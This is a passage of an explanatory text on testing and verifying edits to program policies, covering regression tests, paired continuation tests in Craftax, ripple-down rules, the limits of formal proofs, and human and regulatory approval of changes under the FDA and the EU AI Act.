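For many policies, nobody has equations that a solver could use. Bastani and colleagues could prove that their toy Pong player never loses, but they couldn't prove the same for their Atari player because they had no equations for the real Atari game. They could still compute how far the inputs would have to shift before the Atari tree changed its action. This took under three seconds for each of five states, but the result doesn't show who wins.

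When a proof is impossible, the editor has to run the program. A *regression test* reruns earlier cases to check that a change hasn't broken what worked before. The simplest version feeds a large set of recorded states to the old and new programs. If their outputs differ anywhere outside the edit's firing region, the editor has changed something by mistake. The Craftax researchers used a stricter test, which compares the programs action by action and fails a game at the first difference. Their reorganised program matched the original on all 12.4 million decisions in 256 new games.

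Agreement outside the firing region is easy to test, but it is harder to tell whether the new actions lead to trouble later. Complete games from the usual starts may never reach the edited rule, and they are unlikely to include a rare failure. For the CartPole policy that failed from 12 starts in 100 million, a test of 1,000 games would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including one. If a program passes n independent random games without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). After 1,000 such games, the rate could still be about 0.3%, which may be far too high for a safety rule.

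A more efficient test starts where the edit matters. *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* describes how to do this in a survival game where the player must descend through increasingly hard floors to reach the last one:

1. Run the old program and save the complete state of the game, along with the program's memory, when it reaches the situation that the edit concerns.
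2. Continue from that saved state twice, once with the old program and once with the new one, using the same random seed.
3. Play both games to the end and compare the results that matter, rather than whether the next small goal was reached.
4. Repeat from many saved states, then test the new program in complete games from fresh starts.

Both runs start from the same state with the same random outcomes, so comparing them is much less noisy than comparing two separate sets of games. The last step is necessary because the old program produced the saved states, and the edited program may reach different ones.

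Step 3 matters because an edit can improve a rule's immediate result but make the final outcome worse. Suppose one version of a rule completes its task 90% of the time but leaves the player so weak that only 20% of those games end well. Another completes it 80% of the time, and half of those games end well. The first version succeeds overall in 18% of games and the second in 40%. Across 15 real edits, those that did more to help the player reach the next floor tended to do less to help the player reach the last one (a rank correlation of −0.71). One edit lowered the share of games that reached floor 3 by 1.85 percentage points but raised the share that reached the last floor by 4.33 points.

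A test should also apply an edit as often as it would run in real use. The researchers took 15 edits that looked helpful when the program used them once, then let the program use them whenever they applied. Nine of them then helped less or did harm. An editor who tests the CartPole rule for a single time step would miss the harm it does, because one push to the left does little damage but eight in a row drop the pole.

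Pairing also shows losses that an average hides. Two rounds of edits raised the share of games that reached the last floor from 14% to 31%. Of 2,048 test games, the new program won 517 that the old one had lost, but it also lost 156 that the old one had won. An editor who cares about a safety rule should check games like those 156 for any in which the new program breaks it.

### Keeping the case behind each correction

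A regression suite is more useful if it records why each rule exists. Compton and colleagues' method for expert systems, known as *ripple-down rules*, does this by storing the case that prompted each correction. Applied to CartPole, with the correction written as an exception to the faulty rule, it could look like this:

```
if cart_position > 2.0:        LEFT      # case A: position 2.1, angle -0.06
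    except if pole_angle > 0:  RIGHT     # case B: position 2.05, angle 0.05
```

The expert writes the exception by comparing the new case with the one stored for the old rule and choosing a condition that separates them. Here, the pole leans right in case B and left in case A. The system then checks that case A still gets its original answer.

This check takes little effort, and it would have helped the hospital whose lead-test alert stopped working. A stored case of a two-year-old who needed the test would have failed as soon as somebody added the two impossible conditions. But the method suits diagnosis better than control, because a stored case holds one situation and one right answer, while a policy's mistake may become visible only many steps later. For a policy, an editor should store the starting state and the outcome the program must reach or avoid, then rerun the whole sequence.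 The expert also has to know the right action, which isn't obvious near the end of the CartPole track.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof about a policy, like a shield's guarantee, depends on the model of the policy's environment. The linear CartPole model is accurate for small angles but becomes less accurate as the pole tips further. Zhu, Magill and colleagues also simplify some equations, and warn that their way of dividing time into steps can be a poor match for a highly nonlinear system. They can allow for limited errors by proving that the program is safe under every disturbance up to a given size. But someone has to choose that size, and the disturbance from a gust of wind or a worn motor may exceed it.

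The specification can also be wrong. If it was written for the old program, it may omit a behavior that the edit puts at risk. For example, an editor who adds a rule for rescuing divers in Seaquest might reuse a specification about oxygen and never check whether the submarine can still dodge sharks.

The proof usually doesn't cover perception. If a camera places the cart at 1.95 metres when it is at 2.05, a rule for positions above 2.0 doesn't fire, although the proof assumes that it does. An editor can cover small errors by proving the rule for every reading within, say, 0.1 metres of the true position, but this doesn't help when the camera doesn't detect an object.

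A failed proof may be a false alarm caused by boxes that are slightly too big. In König and colleagues' MountainCar task, 98.6% of the start regions without a proof contained a real failure, so an editor should take a failed proof seriously in that task. Other tasks or cruder models may produce many more false alarms. The best next step is to run the program from the start that the checker reports and see whether it fails.

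### Who approves the change?

A person has to decide whether the specification is right and whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because solvers and test scores can't settle either question. Ideally, someone other than the person who made the edit should also approve it.

*AutoCedar* (2026) offers one way to organise such approvals, also for rules about access to data. A language model turns each sentence of a written requirement into small statements, which a reviewer approves before the system writes the policy. If the reviewer later finds a mistake, the system withdraws only the approvals it affects and sends only the affected sentences back to the model. It then checks the whole new policy against the complete plan. The system also records which sentence each rule came from, so a later editor can find out why a rule exists.

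In regulated fields, the law may require outside approval for an edit. The US Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of a medical device submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will test each one and what the risks are. Once the agency authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. Such a plan could cover moving a cutoff within a stated range, but probably not adding an override rule that nobody foresaw.

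The EU's AI Act draws a similar line. It requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a *substantial modification*, though for many kinds of system the provider carries out the assessment itself. A modification is substantial if it happens after the system is on the market or in use, the provider's original assessment didn't foresee it, and it either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. The Act treats a customer who makes such a change as the provider, so a hospital that adds its own rule to a high-risk system could take on the legal duties of the company that built it.
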